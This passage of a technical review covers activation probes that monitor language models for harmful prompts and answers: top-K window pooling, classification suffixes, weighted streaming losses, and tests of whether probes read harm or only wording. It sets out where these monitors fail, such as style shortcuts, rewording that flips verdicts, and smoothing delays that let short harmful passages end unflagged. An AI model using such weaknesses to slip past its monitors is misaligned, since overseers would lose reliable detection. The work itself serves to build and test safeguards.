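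Part of the apparent progress during the search was luck, because a search that keeps the best validation scores also keeps designs that happened to get a good random seed. The researchers reduced this effect by training each design with several seeds. They advise starting with a short run, checking the results on measures that the search is not optimising, and fixing the scoring before starting a longer run.

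### Averaging the highest windows

He and colleagues attribute many false alarms on harmless expert questions to softmax and maximum pooling, which let a few high-scoring tokens decide the result. Their alternative averages the K highest rolling means, with K = 8 and windows of 16 tokens:

z = (1/K) × (sum of the K highest window means)

Averaging the top eight windows does not by itself require more than one suspicious token, although it is meant to ensure that several windows agree before the probe flags anything. The windows overlap, and a single token belongs to 16 of them. One token with a logit of +50 among tokens at −1 raises all 16 windows to about +2.2, so the average of the top eight is also about +2.2.

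He and colleagues add a training penalty that may do more to prevent isolated spikes in the scores of harmless prompts. On harmless examples only, it penalises differences among the window scores, with the highest-scoring windows counting most, so an isolated spike raises the training loss. They found that applying the penalty to harmful examples, where the evidence may be scattered, made detection worse.

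The combined method raised recall at a 1% false positive rate by 35.55% relative to strong earlier probes designed to score text as it arrives. On chemical-weapons exchanges, it beat the softmax-weighted window probe it builds on by 1.6 to 7.9 points of log-space AUROC, depending on the model, but only by 0.3 to 1.1 points on the general high-stakes datasets of McKenzie and colleagues. On those general datasets, it also trailed the best simple rule by up to 1.4 points.

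The weapons exchanges have a mean length of about 3,000 tokens and the high-stakes ones about 300, which fits the pattern that simply averaging the token scores is good enough for short text. The two groups also differ in how precisely their labels define the target, so length may not be the whole explanation.

### Asking the model to classify the input

Another way to avoid pooling is to make the last token more informative. The system appends a short instruction, called a suffix, to classify the text above it, and the probe reads the activation at the end of that instruction. This encourages the model to gather the relevant evidence at that position. The probe also reads the same token every time, instead of whichever token ends the request.

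Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, tested this method, which they call prompted probing, on a version of GPT-4o, using tasks that included detecting harassment and violence. It needed less training data than an ordinary probe and generalised better, for example between English and other languages. When no prompt was used, averaging activation vectors scaled to equal length did substantially worse than reading the last token. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite, but the two studies used different models, data and scaling, so neither ranking can be assumed to hold in other settings.

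Tillman and Mossing compared naming the category both before and after the passage with naming it only afterwards. Suppose a system checks a 1,000-token conversation for ten categories, with a 30-token instruction for each. If the category comes first, the model has to reprocess the conversation for every category, which takes at least 10,300 tokens. If it comes only at the end, the model can process the conversation once and then each instruction, which takes 1,300 tokens.

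This takes even less compute if the system appends the suffix to the conversation exactly as the model has already processed it, because the model caches its intermediate results for earlier tokens and only has to process the suffix. The system then restores the cache to its earlier state, so the suffix doesn't change the user's answer.

Cunningham and colleagues compared a suffix probe with the EMA and mean probes on bioweapons prompts. The suffix and EMA probes performed about equally well, better than a dedicated classifier using 2% as much compute as the monitored model but worse than one using 9%. The mean probe did worse than a classifier using 0.6%. In the researchers' illustrative figures, the suffix probe uses 3% as much compute as the monitored model and the EMA probe uses 0.1%. The suffix also delays the answer slightly, so the EMA probe was the better choice on these prompts.

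*Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) tested which part of the instruction produces the benefit. It compared suffixes of similar length on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B, using linear probes on the activations at the end of the suffix. One suffix was an unrelated fact about the ocean, and another was an instruction to read the message carefully. Two others were instructions to classify the input, one as "A" or "B" without explaining what the letters meant, and the other as "malicious" or "benign".

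For each of nine datasets with malicious prompts, they trained the probe on the other datasets and tested it on the one left out. The table shows the average change from using no suffix, in percentage points:

| Suffix | AUROC, Llama | AUROC, Qwen | AUROC, Gemma | Recall at 1% false positives, Llama | Recall, Qwen | Recall, Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Unrelated fact | −0.14 | +0.07 | +1.29 | – | – | – |
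| Read carefully | −0.44 | +0.76 | +0.61 | −9.1 | +4.7 | +17.3 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.61 | +1.18 | +2.71 | −8.4 | +4.2 | +17.6 |
| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.82 | +0.59 | +3.23 | +19.6 | +4.5 | +24.2 |

The instruction with the real criterion improved AUROC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset. The A/B instruction raised AUROC about as much, so most of the gain came from simply asking for a classification. The wording still mattered, since an instruction to classify the message by its length lowered AUROC by 1.56 points on Llama.

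The results differ for recall at a 1% false positive rate. On Llama, naming the real classes raised recall by 19.6 points, while the A/B instruction lowered it by 8.4. Recall at one threshold is a noisy measure, but naming the real classes beat the A/B instruction on all nine datasets for both Llama and Gemma. A monitor has to work at a low false positive rate, so its suffix should name the classes it is meant to detect.

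The reason for the gain is only partly clear. On Gemma without a suffix, the mean-difference directions for different attack sources were nearly perpendicular, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18. A classification suffix raised this to 0.90, which would help a probe trained on some sources to detect others. On Llama, the mean-difference direction already transferred well to new sources without a suffix, but it had the largest gain in AUROC, so something else must have helped there.

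Suffixes also helped probes that pool over all tokens, including attention and MultiMax-style probes, but for these it mattered less whether the suffix asked the model to classify. On Gemma at layer 47, a suffix that named the real classes raised the MultiMax-style probe's AUROC from 90.8 to 95.4, and one that stated the fact about the ocean raised it to 95.3. At layer 40, the same kind of probe scored 95.6 with no suffix. Trying another layer may therefore improve a pooled probe as much as adding a suffix, without adding tokens for the model to process.

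## Scoring an answer while it is being written

A monitor that can stop an answer partway through has to decide at every token whether to stop it, using only the text so far, but it is usually trained on labels for whole exchanges.

### What the ordinary loss does to a harmless opening

Suppose two exchanges begin with the same 90 harmless tokens, but one ends with 10 tokens of dangerous instructions and the other stays harmless. The probe gives any given opening token the same score p in both exchanges. The cross-entropy loss at that token is −ln p in the harmful exchange and −ln(1 − p) in the harmless one. The sum of the two losses is smallest at p = 0.5. If one in five exchanges with this opening turned harmful, the average loss would be smallest at p = 0.2.

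The ordinary loss trains the probe to predict how an exchange will end, but a monitor that stops the answer at the first high score has to detect harm that is already present. If harmless openings score 0.5, the operator must either accept false alarms on them or raise the threshold and miss some real harm.

### Smoothing the logits and weighting the loss

In January 2026 Cunningham and colleagues published a training method for this problem in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. It processes each training exchange in four steps:

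1. Compute the linear probe's logit z_t at every token.
2. Average each logit with the 15 before it: z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t−1) + … + z_(t−15))/16.
3. Give each position a weight that grows with its averaged logit: w_t = e^(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_j e^(z̄_j/τ), with the temperature τ set to 1.
4. Compute the cross-entropy loss at each position from z̄_t and the exchange's label, multiply it by w_t and add up the results.

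The loss starts at token 16, where the first full window ends. For shorter exchanges, the probe averages all the tokens and makes one prediction.

The averaging reduces the effect of stray tokens, as rolling means do in pooling. The weighting resembles McKenzie and colleagues' softmax pooling rule, but that rule averages logits and then computes a single loss, whereas this method computes a loss at every position and averages the losses.

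The two exchanges with the shared opening show why the weighting helps. If training starts with every logit at zero, all positions have equal weight, and the opening has 90% of the weight in both exchanges. The two labels push the opening's score in opposite directions and cancel out. The dangerous ending appears only with the label "harmful", so its logits rise. As they rise, the weight moves to the ending. Suppose the averaged logits have reached −4 on the opening and +4 on the ending, ignoring windows that span the boundary:

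| Part of the harmful exchange | Tokens | Averaged logit | e^z̄ per token | Total | Share of the loss weight |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Opening | 90 | −4 | 0.018 | 1.6 | 0.3% |
| Harmful ending | 10 | +4 | 54.6 | 546 | 99.7% |

In the harmless exchange, all 100 tokens score about −4, so the opening keeps 90% of the weight. The label "harmless" now influences the opening's score about 300 times as strongly as the label "harmful", and the best value of p falls from 0.5 to about 0.003. Ant Group's *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026), which describes open probes for 29 models, likewise argues that because the weights add up to 1 within each exchange, the probe learns to score a harmless opening mostly from exchanges that stay harmless.

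The weighting also penalises false alarms heavily. If a harmless exchange has one averaged logit of +4 and 99 of −4, the high one receives 97% of the weight and the loss is 3.9, compared with 0.06 under even weights. This suits the monitor, because a single flag stops the rest of the answer. Weighting positions by their distance from zero would not work, because the opening at −4 would count as much per token as the ending at +4 and would keep 90% of the weight.

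### The moving average at run time

When the probe scores an answer as it is being written, Cunningham and colleagues replace the 16-token window with an exponential moving average. The system then stores only the latest average for each conversation, instead of the last 16 logits. They didn't try the moving average during training, because the window worked well and was easy to implement.

The two kinds of smoothing are similar if the moving average gives each new logit a weight of about 2/17, or 0.12, because the logits in both averages then have the same mean age. He et al. tried weights of 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 with probes of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B. Performance was best at 0.1 and fell steadily as the weight rose.

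Smoothing delays detection. For example, if the raw logits jump from −4 to +4 when the harm begins, a moving average with a weight of 0.1 rises above zero at the seventh harmful token, and the mean of a 16-token window does so at the ninth. A threshold above zero lengthens the delay. A very short harmful passage can therefore end before the probe flags it.

### How much the smoothing and weighting help

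Cunningham and colleagues trained versions of the probe without smoothing, without weighting and without either, and tested them on the same collected attacks they had used to compare numbers of layers. Attacks succeeded most often against the version with neither. Smoothing or weighting alone lowered the success rate, and using both lowered it the most, to about 1.4%. A smoothing window of around 16 tokens worked best, while shorter and much longer windows let more attacks through.

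They also tested a more direct way to match training to use. A monitor can't withdraw a flag, so the probe's prediction at each token can be the highest probability it has reached so far. However, each prediction then trains the probe only at the position that produced the maximum, which can make the probe hard to optimise. A more gradual version starts with ordinary per-token predictions and shifts to the running maximum during training. The weighted loss did better than either method, both of which Sharma and colleagues had proposed for their earlier classifiers.

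These results come from one company's model and data, so the reproduction in *SingProbe Technical Report* is useful. Ant Group researchers trained probes on their own Ling-3.0-flash model using an evenly weighted loss, Anthropic's loss and a modified version of Anthropic's loss, with the same data and probe architecture each time. Their probe reads three layers through a small attention block, so it isn't linear, and their labels cover many kinds of unsafe content.

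They also built a benchmark, SingStreamBench, because the unsafe answers in most existing datasets turn harmful near the start, so a detector can do well just by reacting to the request. The benchmark has 210 examples that people checked, and a larger version has 2,428. A language model judged each answer one sentence at a time, along with the sentences before it, to find where the answer becomes unsafe. In one group of examples, a model continues a safe opening safely, as in the harmless half of the shared-opening example.

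The table reports F1 averaged over eight datasets and AUROC averaged over three. Token AUROC is the chance that a random token from the unsafe part of an answer scores higher than a random safe token.

| Training loss | F1, whole answers | AUROC, whole answers | AUROC, tokens |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Even weights | 85.4% | 0.974 | 0.923 |
| Anthropic's weighted loss | 86.5% | 0.988 | 0.948 |
| Modified weighted loss | 87.3% | 0.989 | 0.948 |

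Anthropic's loss improved token AUROC by 0.025 and whole-answer AUROC by 0.014, so the weighting also helps with another model and another kind of probe. A good score for whole answers doesn't guarantee good scores for tokens. Kelp, a method from Alibaba, had the highest whole-answer AUROC in this comparison (0.991) but the lowest token AUROC (0.919).

At the start of training, the scores are mostly noise, and a token that happens to score high gets a large weight, which can amplify the error. The Ant Group researchers therefore modify the loss by multiplying the scores inside the softmax by a factor between 0 and 1 that grows with the spread of the probe's predictions. While the predictions are similar, the factor is near zero and the weights are almost even. The researchers also use probabilities instead of logits in the softmax.

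The modified loss makes little difference to token scores. On the hand-checked examples, token AUROC was 0.960 with the modified loss and 0.953 with Anthropic's. On the larger version, it was 0.929 and 0.934, respectively. F1 on whole answers improved more, though that gain may come from the probabilities as much as from the adaptive factor.

A probe trained with the modified loss still partly predicts whether the text that follows will be unsafe. The researchers took 500 openings that their annotations marked as safe, recorded the probe's score at the end of each, and had the model continue each opening eight times. A separate classifier judged about 2% of the continuations unsafe after the lowest-scoring openings and 43% after the highest-scoring ones. A high score on a safe opening can therefore be a real warning, but most continuations were safe even in the highest-scoring group, so a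 monitor that stopped the model there would cut off more safe answers than unsafe ones.

### Finding where the harm begins

Another way to train on whole-answer labels is to let risk accumulate. The detector in *TRACE* (2026) estimates a hazard q_t at each token, which is roughly the chance that the answer turns harmful there, and combines the hazards into

R_t = 1 − (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2)…(1 − q_t)

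Training compares only the final R with the answer's label, so a harmless opening can keep a low score even if the answer later turns harmful. But R never falls, and small hazards add up. To keep R below 5% over a harmless answer of 1,000 tokens, the hazards must average about 0.00005 or less. *TRACE* notes that the token at which R crosses the threshold may not be where the harm begins, because the training data don't mark that point. The same is true of Anthropic's method.

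If the builder can mark where the harm begins, the shared-opening problem disappears, because the opening gets the label "harmless" in both exchanges. But making these labels can take a lot of computation. *SingProbe Technical Report* describes how the developers of Qwen3Guard-Stream, an external classifier that scores text as it arrives, made their labels. They generated several continuations from each point in an answer, measured how many were unsafe and had a language model check the result. With eight continuations at each token, a 500-token answer would need 4,000 generations.

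*From Judgment to Interference* (2025) trains a separate monitor to score both tokens and whole responses, with a constraint that harmful tokens can occur only in harmful responses. The monitor stops the answer once it has flagged k tokens as harmful. Raising k protects against isolated errors, as smoothing does. But the flagged tokens don't have to be close together, so a long answer is more likely to reach the limit by accident.

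Copying the labels from an existing streaming classifier takes fewer resources. In *Run One, Get Two*, Zibakhsh, Aghazadeh and Koushanfar (2026) used the smallest Qwen3Guard-Stream model as the teacher. They sampled 128 positions from each training response and ran the teacher only on responses already labeled "unsafe". They defined the start of the harm as the first pair of consecutive tokens that the teacher labeled unsafe or controversial. They labeled sampled positions before that point 0 and later ones 1. The teacher found a starting point in 88.4% of the unsafe responses. In the rest, they labeled the sampled positions 0, and only the final token kept the label "unsafe".

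They tested the resulting monitor on Qwen3-0.6B with 813 unsafe responses, and compared it with the teacher and with the released SingProbe for that model. The delay is the median number of tokens between the start of the unsafe text and the flag:

| Monitor | Caught at 5% false alarms | Delay | Caught at 1% false alarms | Delay | Added time per token |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3Guard-Stream (teacher) | 84.7% | 7 | 61.0% | 17 | 85.9% |
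| SingProbe | 71.8% | 7 | 48.5% | 12 | 1.6% |
| Monitor trained on the teacher's labels | 83.6% | 5 | 59.5% | 8.3 | 3.5% |

The new monitor caught about 11 to 12 percentage points more unsafe responses than SingProbe, and flagged them sooner. Better labels may be one reason, but the new monitor also adapts the top 14 of the model's 28 layers, training 2.4 million parameters, and was trained on different data from SingProbe. The test responses also come from the teacher's developers, which may favour a monitor that learned from the teacher. Training an ordinary probe on the same labels and data would show how much the labels contribute.

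### When a few technical terms trigger a flag

Weighting the loss towards high-scoring passages can make a probe rely too much on a few words. Suppose a harmful training exchange names a pathogen, and the 16 windows containing the name each have an average logit of +4. Another 64 windows contain other incriminating text and each average +1. The 16 windows with the name receive 83% of the weight, and the loss is 0.07, compared with 0.25 if all 80 were weighted equally. Learning the other evidence therefore reduces the loss by less, and the name can then make the probe flag a harmless conversation. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their external classifiers did.

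In April 2026 He and colleagues, a group that includes two developers of the original method, argued that the training loss is partly to blame. Their reason is that the false alarms persisted even though the earlier training data already included many harmless exchanges on the same subjects. With their top-K pooling, each exchange has a single loss, computed from the average of its eight highest window means, instead of a weighted sum of losses. Their penalty for uneven scores on harmless exchanges is

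penalty = Σ_t p_t (z̄_t − μ)² / Σ_t p_t, where p_t = σ(z̄_t/2)

Here σ is the sigmoid and μ is the mean of the window scores, weighted by p_t so that high-scoring windows count most. The penalty is multiplied by 0.01 and added to the loss. For example, suppose a technical term in a harmless exchange raises 16 windows to +2, while the other 84 stay at −4. Then μ is about −0.8 and the penalty is about 8.9, which adds 0.09 to a top-K loss of 2.13. If every window scored −4, the penalty would be zero.

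He and colleagues tested the two changes separately. The table shows log-space AUROC, the measure that concentrates on false positive rates between 0.1% and 10%, in per cent:

| Training method | Biological, Llama | Biological, Qwen | Biological, Gemma | Chemical, Llama | Chemical, Qwen | Chemical, Gemma |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Softmax-weighted loss | 65.4 | 60.9 | 70.5 | 78.9 | 73.5 | 76.4 |
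| Softmax-weighted loss with penalty | 69.0 | 63.2 | 72.8 | 79.3 | 74.4 | 77.3 |
| Top-K pooling | 78.8 | 77.7 | 82.9 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 77.6 |
| Top-K pooling with penalty | 82.2 | 80.5 | 84.6 | 81.7 | 76.2 | 78.1 |

Most of the improvement comes from top-K pooling, which added 12 to 17 points on the biological tests. The penalty added another 2 to 3. On the chemical tests, both changes together added 1.7 to 2.8 points. The main text reports chemical gains of 4.0 points for Llama and 7.9 for Qwen, which don't match these detailed results. The 2.8-point gain for Llama is close to the variation between training runs.

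The biological score averages two datasets. One combines about 7,000 attacks collected by Anthropic with 11,000 harmless, general chatbot conversations. The other is a private set of harmful and harmless conversations about biology. On Qwen, the new method beat the softmax-weighted loss by 7 points on the attacks and, judging from the published averages, by about 32 on the biology conversations. On Gemma, the gains were about 1 and 27. The method therefore helps most where harmful and harmless exchanges use the same vocabulary, which is what He and colleagues designed it for. On the biology conversations, it beat the best competing probe by less, about 15 points on Llama, 14 on Qwen and 1 on Gemma. The best competing probe on Llama and Gemma was plain softmax pooling, which scores an exchange only once it is complete.

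The headline gain of 35.55% in recall at a 1% false positive rate may be in percentage points, because the 16.80% gain in log-space AUROC that the paper also reports is exactly the difference between 82.15 and 65.35, the biological scores on Llama. The gain is large either way, but it appears to come from one model on the tests where the method did best.

The reason top-K pooling works so well is less clear. One passage can supply all eight windows because they overlap, so the gain may not come from agreement between separate passages. Selecting windows that don't overlap would show whether such agreement matters. The number of windows matters, since both 4 and 16 did worse than 8 on Llama.

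On the general high-stakes data of McKenzie and colleagues, the new method's average gain over the softmax-weighted loss was small, but the differences on individual datasets were larger. On Llama, the new method scored 55.6% on conversations in which the model uses software tools, compared with 51.0% for the softmax-weighted loss. On medical reports it scored 79.9%, compared with 86.2%, and it also scored lower than the softmax-weighted loss there on Qwen and Gemma. Across the high-stakes datasets on Llama, the new probe averaged 66.5%, compared with 74.0% for a language model fine-tuned as a classifier. Someone building a probe for a similarly broad target has little reason to expect top-K pooling to help.

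Long expert conversations remain difficult even in the biological domain. A legitimate discussion that uses technical terms throughout can score high in many windows, so requiring several high-scoring windows may not prevent a false alarm.

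## Testing whether the probe reads harm or only wording

A probe that flags a legitimate conversation because of its technical terms may have learned the vocabulary of the harmful training examples instead of what makes them harmful. High accuracy on held-out prompts can't rule this out if those prompts come from the same sources as the training set, because the words that separate harmful from harmless prompts in training also separate them in the test.

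### The test procedure

Four tests help to distinguish a probe that detects harm from one that detects wording:

1. Train a second classifier on the same examples, but give it only the words of each prompt. If it does about as well as the probe, the test set gives no evidence that the activations helped.
2. Train the probe on every dataset except one, test it on that one, and repeat until each dataset has been the test set.
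3. Test the probe on pairs of prompts that share a topic and vocabulary but differ in intent, such as a request to analyse a piece of malware and a request to deploy it.
4. Count the false alarms on harmless prompts that sound harmful.

The false-alarm test uses prompts from two public datasets. XSTest, which Tsatsos also used to choose layers, has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones of ten types, including homonyms, figures of speech and historical events. OR-Bench has a "hard" subset of 1,319 prompts that sound harmful but that its moderation process labeled safe, and another 655 prompts that the process labeled toxic.

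A simple text-only classifier is naive Bayes. It starts from the ratio of harmful to harmless training prompts and adjusts it for every word:

z = ln[P(harmful)/P(harmless)] + Σ_w n_w ln[P(w | harmful)/P(w | harmless)]

where n_w is the number of times the word w occurs in the prompt. If "bomb" is 100 times as common in harmful prompts as in harmless ones, each occurrence adds ln 100, or 4.6, to the logit. The formula is a linear probe with word counts in place of activations. Logistic regression on word counts has the same form but fits the weights to the labels. Researchers usually apply it to TF-IDF features, which are word counts that give less weight to words found in most prompts.

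### Probes trained on datasets that differ in style

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang and colleagues first repeated the standard test. They trained each probe on one harmless and one harmful dataset, using at most 500 prompts from each and holding out a fifth of the prompts for testing. The probes classified more than 98% of the held-out prompts correctly for every combination of model and dataset. Naive Bayes classifiers using single words and word pairs scored between 84% and 100%, mostly above 95%, so the words alone were nearly enough to tell these datasets apart.

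The researchers then tested the probes on three datasets that they had left out of training: Dolly, which is harmless, and HarmBench and AdvBench, which are harmful. The harmless training prompts came from Alpaca throughout. The table shows four of the seven models:

| Model | Harmful training set | Accuracy, familiar sources | Dolly flagged | HarmBench flagged | AdvBench flagged |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
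| Gemma-3-27B | BeaverTailsEval | 100.0% | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.5% | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 14.4% | 13.0% | 16.7% |
| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 5.4% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 99.6% | 16.0% | 30.5% | 43.4% |
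| | ForbiddenQuestions | 99.4% | 11.0% | 2.0% | 2.3% |

The largest drop was on Gemma-3-27B, where a probe with 99.4% accuracy on familiar sources flagged none of the HarmBench prompts. The probes used their default thresholds, and a badly placed threshold could account for part of the drop but not all of it. When ForbiddenQuestions was the harmful training set, the probes on four of the seven models flagged a larger share of the harmless Dolly prompts than of either harmful dataset.

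Grammar is a likely reason. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands such as "Give three tips for staying healthy", so a probe can separate the two by sentence form. It would then label AdvBench's harmful prompts as harmless, because they are also commands, and flag some of Dolly's many ordinary questions as harmful.

To test how much sentence form influences the probes, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the dangerous words in harmful prompts with harmless ones while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites. After GPT-4o paraphrased the rewrites, the probes flagged at most 17%. On Llama-3.1-8B, the probe flagged 79% of the rewritten AdvBench prompts before paraphrasing and 4% after.

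The original phrasing therefore raised the scores greatly. But some of the rewrites are strange, because GPT-4o was told to pick similar-sounding words ("launder money" became "lauder clothes"), and paraphrasing may also have made them read more naturally. Paraphrasing the harmful originals in the same way would be a useful control. If the probe stopped flagging those too, it would be relying almost entirely on phrasing.

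The probes also reacted to individual words. They flagged 40–80% of XSTest's safe prompts.

Changing the type of probe made little difference. On Gemma-3-4B, a support vector machine, logistic regression and an MLP with 100 hidden units all scored 99% on familiar data but correctly classified only 23–30% of the harmless rewrites. Probes on base models, which have had no safety training, also failed on AdvBench. The base model scored higher than the instruction-tuned model in two of the three AdvBench comparisons, although Wang and colleagues describe the instruction-tuned models as marginally better.

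### Holding out one dataset at a time

Each of those probes learned from a single harmful dataset. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained on many at once, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets of jailbreaks, harmful requests, harmless text and prompt injections (instructions hidden in material that a model reads). With two related datasets merged, this left 17 for leave-one-dataset-out evaluation. The score for dataset D_i is

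s_i = M(f_(−i), D_i)

where f_(−i) is a probe trained on all the other datasets and M is a measure such as accuracy.

On Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary five-fold cross-validation gave an AUROC of 0.996, while leave-one-dataset-out evaluation gave 0.912. The gap was 8 points on Gemma-3-27B and about 15 and 17 points on two small Qwen models. Part of it may come from combining scores from 17 separately trained probes, because AUROC falls if their scales differ. Accuracy on individual datasets avoids that problem. Six datasets have official test splits, which allows a comparison with a probe that trained on the same source:

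| Dataset | Accuracy, source in training | Accuracy, source held out |
|---|---:|---:|
| mosscap | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| jayavibhav | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| qualifire | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| enron | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| safeguard | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| deepset | 80.2% | 77.7% |

The size of the drop is hard to predict. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of prompt injections, while a probe on the smallest Qwen model detected none.

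Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only harmful or only harmless prompts, so a probe can label those prompts correctly just by recognising their source. A linear classifier on the same activations identified the correct dataset 89% of the time. Yet removing the 16 directions that best identified the dataset made the probe slightly worse overall. Accuracy rose by 21 points on one held-out dataset and fell by 34 on another, which suggests that some of those directions also carry information about harm. Fomin tried seven standard remedies in all, including reweighting the examples and training against a classifier that predicts the source. None changed the overall result by more than 2 points.

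More varied training data may help more than these remedies. Fomin's probe on Llama-3.1-8B, trained on 16 other datasets, caught 91% of AdvBench and 43% of HarmBench. Wang and colleagues' best probe on the same model, trained on one harmful dataset, caught 42% and 29%. The two studies also differ in prompt formatting and probe type, so variety may not explain the whole difference.

A probe that flags too many prompts as harmful can also get high accuracy on a dataset that contains only harmful prompts. David and Fomin avoid this problem by computing a separate AUROC for each such held-out dataset, ranking its harmful prompts against one shared pool of harmless prompts.

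### Whether the activations represent harm

Wang and colleagues' experiments support the conclusion that probes learn superficial patterns when the training classes differ in style. This is narrower than their own conclusion that learning such patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm".

An example shows why the two conclusions differ. Suppose an activation has one coordinate for style and one for harm. The harmful training prompts lie around (2, 1) and the harmless ones around (0, 0), with the same scatter in both coordinates. The mean-difference probe has weights (2, 1) and an offset of −2.5. A harmless prompt in the harmful style, at (2, 0), gets a logit of +1.5, so the probe flags it. A harmful prompt in the harmless style, at (0, 1), gets −1.5, so the probe misses it. Wang and colleagues found these same errors, yet the harm coordinate alone would classify all four kinds of prompt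 correctly. The probe gives style more weight because style separates the training classes more widely than harm does.

In the same study, three of the models correctly classified 96.5–100% of prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench when asked directly whether each prompt was safe. This suggests that the models do distinguish harm, but they could also have used differences in style between the datasets. Asking them to classify the bread-for-bomb rewrites would be a better test. A direct question also makes the model do extra processing, so the answer may not be readable from the activations of the prompt alone.

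Other probes have transferred much better. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, a direction fitted on AdvBench separated harmful requests in HarmBench and JailbreakBench from harmless ones with an AUROC of at least 0.96. AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of threshold, which partly explains the contrast with Wang and colleagues' results. But all three harmful datasets consist largely of short, blunt commands, so similar wording may also help the direction transfer.

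He et al. report that probes trained on a base model reached AUROCs of up to 98.85% on versions of the model fine-tuned to use character-level ciphers. A probe that depended on the literal characters would fail on enciphered text. But the model may decode the cipher internally, in which case the probe could be detecting the decoded trigger words.

### Comparing probes with text-only classifiers

A better test uses training data in which alarming words appear in both classes. Tsatsos trained linear probes on XSTest and compared them with logistic regression on TF-IDF features from the same prompts. The best text-only classifier used sequences of three to five characters and had an AUROC of 0.728, compared with 0.679 for single words and 0.508 for prompt length. Tsatsos held out whole groups of prompts with shared wording, so the alarming words in the test prompts did not appear in the training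 data.

Tsatsos then trained both classifiers on all of XSTest and tested them on OR-Bench:

| Classifier | AUROC, XSTest | AUROC, OR-Bench | Harmless OR-Bench prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Best text-only classifier | 0.728 | 0.640 | – |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.878 | 0.747 | 29% |
| Probe, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.908 | 0.669 | 35% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-14B | 0.899 | 0.702 | 42% |
| Probe, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.931 | 0.840 | 29% |

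On XSTest, the probes had an advantage of 0.15 to 0.20, and they did better in all eight test groups on all four models. This suggests that the probes detect more than keywords. On OR-Bench, the advantage ranged from 0.03 to 0.20, and the two uncertainty ranges overlapped for Llama-3.1-8B.

At the default threshold, the probes flagged 59–81% of OR-Bench's toxic prompts and at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions, but also 29–42% of OR-Bench's harmless prompts that sound harmful. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. OR-Bench's labels come from automated moderation, so some of the apparent false alarms may be labelling errors, but probably too few to explain why the probes flagged about a third of the harmless prompts that sound harmful.

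Even the XSTest result doesn't prove that the probes detect harm. A word-count classifier trained on 450 prompts has no information about words that don't appear in them. The language model was trained on far more text and gives related words similar activations, so a probe can respond to a synonym of an alarming word even if the synonym wasn't in the probe's training data. A stronger baseline would use a sentence-embedding model, which turns a text into a vector that reflects its general meaning. If a probe beats word counts but not sentence embeddings, it may be detecting only the topic.

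### Pairs with the same topic and different intent

Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, tested probes on 450 pairs of requests. Each pair has one request for harmful help and one for help with legitimate work, drafted by language models to have the same topic and similar phrasing. Schwarz reviewed and labelled all of them by hand.

The main probes were mean-difference probes trained on 100 AdvBench and 100 Alpaca prompts. Schwarz set each probe's threshold to catch about 95% of a separate set of AdvBench prompts, then applied the probe unchanged. The table gives results for the main set of 70 pairs. "Familiar task" means separating other AdvBench prompts from XSTest's safe prompts.

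| Model | AUROC, familiar task | AUROC, pairs | Pairs ranked correctly | Harmful requests flagged | Harmless partners flagged | XSTest safe prompts flagged |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 58 of 70 | 100% | 99% | 0% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 62 of 70 | 99% | 99% | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 81% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 65 of 70 | 100% | 97% | 0.4% |
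| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 65 of 70 | 94% | 69% | 0% |

The probes ranked the harmful request above its harmless partner in 83–93% of pairs but still flagged most of the harmless partners. This can happen because topics shift the scores. If the harmful and harmless requests score 9 and 8 in one pair and 6 and 5 in another, both pairs are in the right order, but any threshold that catches the harmful 6 also flags the harmless 8. Choosing a new threshold on some pairs and testing it on the rest still left an average error of 23–33% across the two classes.

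Other kinds of probe trained on the same AdvBench and Alpaca prompts made the opposite mistake, missing harmful requests. Logistic regression, an MLP and a support vector machine caught only 20–67% of the harmful requests, while flagging at most 21% of the harmless partners.

Two text-only classifiers had AUROCs of 0.976 and 0.987 on the familiar task but only 0.535 and 0.567 on the pairs, close to guessing. The mean-difference probes scored at least 0.13 higher than both classifiers on the pairs, so the activations carried some information about intent that the text-only classifiers had not learned.

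The false alarms in this experiment would have been hard to predict from XSTest, where Schwarz's probes flagged at most 1.2% of the safe prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes flagged 40–80% of the same prompts, though different training sets and thresholds probably explain much of the difference. XSTest contains many questions, and a probe that learned harm from AdvBench's commands could classify them as safe because they are phrased as questions. A probe with a low false positive rate on XSTest may therefore still flag many other harmless prompts that sound harmful.

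### Removing telltale words and training on pairs

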